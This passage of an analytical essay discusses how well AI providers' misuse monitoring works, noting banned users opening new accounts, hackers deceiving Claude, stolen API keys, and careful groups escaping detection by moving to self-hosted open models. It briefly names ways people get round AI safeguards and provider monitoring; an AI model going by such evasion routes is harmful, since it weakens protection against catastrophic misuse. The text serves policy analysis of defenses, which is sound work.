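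Ease of use seems to matter a lot when people choose a model. After OpenAI banned her, Van Rootselaar opened another ChatGPT account. The state-sponsored hackers of 2025 deceived Claude, and the activist who attacked political parties used stolen keys to reach it, although both could have downloaded an unrestricted model instead. The most capable open models are too large for an ordinary computer, so most people would have to rent a bigger one, and the rental company would then have their names and payment details even if it never saw the conversations.

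These examples are a biased sample, because companies can catch only people who keep using their services. A careful group that had moved to its own servers would not appear in any of their reports. This is a bigger problem for catastrophic misuse than for ordinary crime. A fraud team that catches the careless 80% of thieves has done well, but the person most likely to finish a biological weapon is patient and careful, and so is also the most likely to have stopped using these services.

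Monitoring is most useful against impulsive people and criminals who want the best model available, and least useful against a disciplined group with time and money. Defenses that don't depend on the model, such as screening DNA orders, matter more against that group. The threshold for telling the police also affects how well monitoring works. If users believe that a dark joke or a draft chapter can lead to a police visit, more of them will move to unmonitored models, including some of the people worth worrying about.
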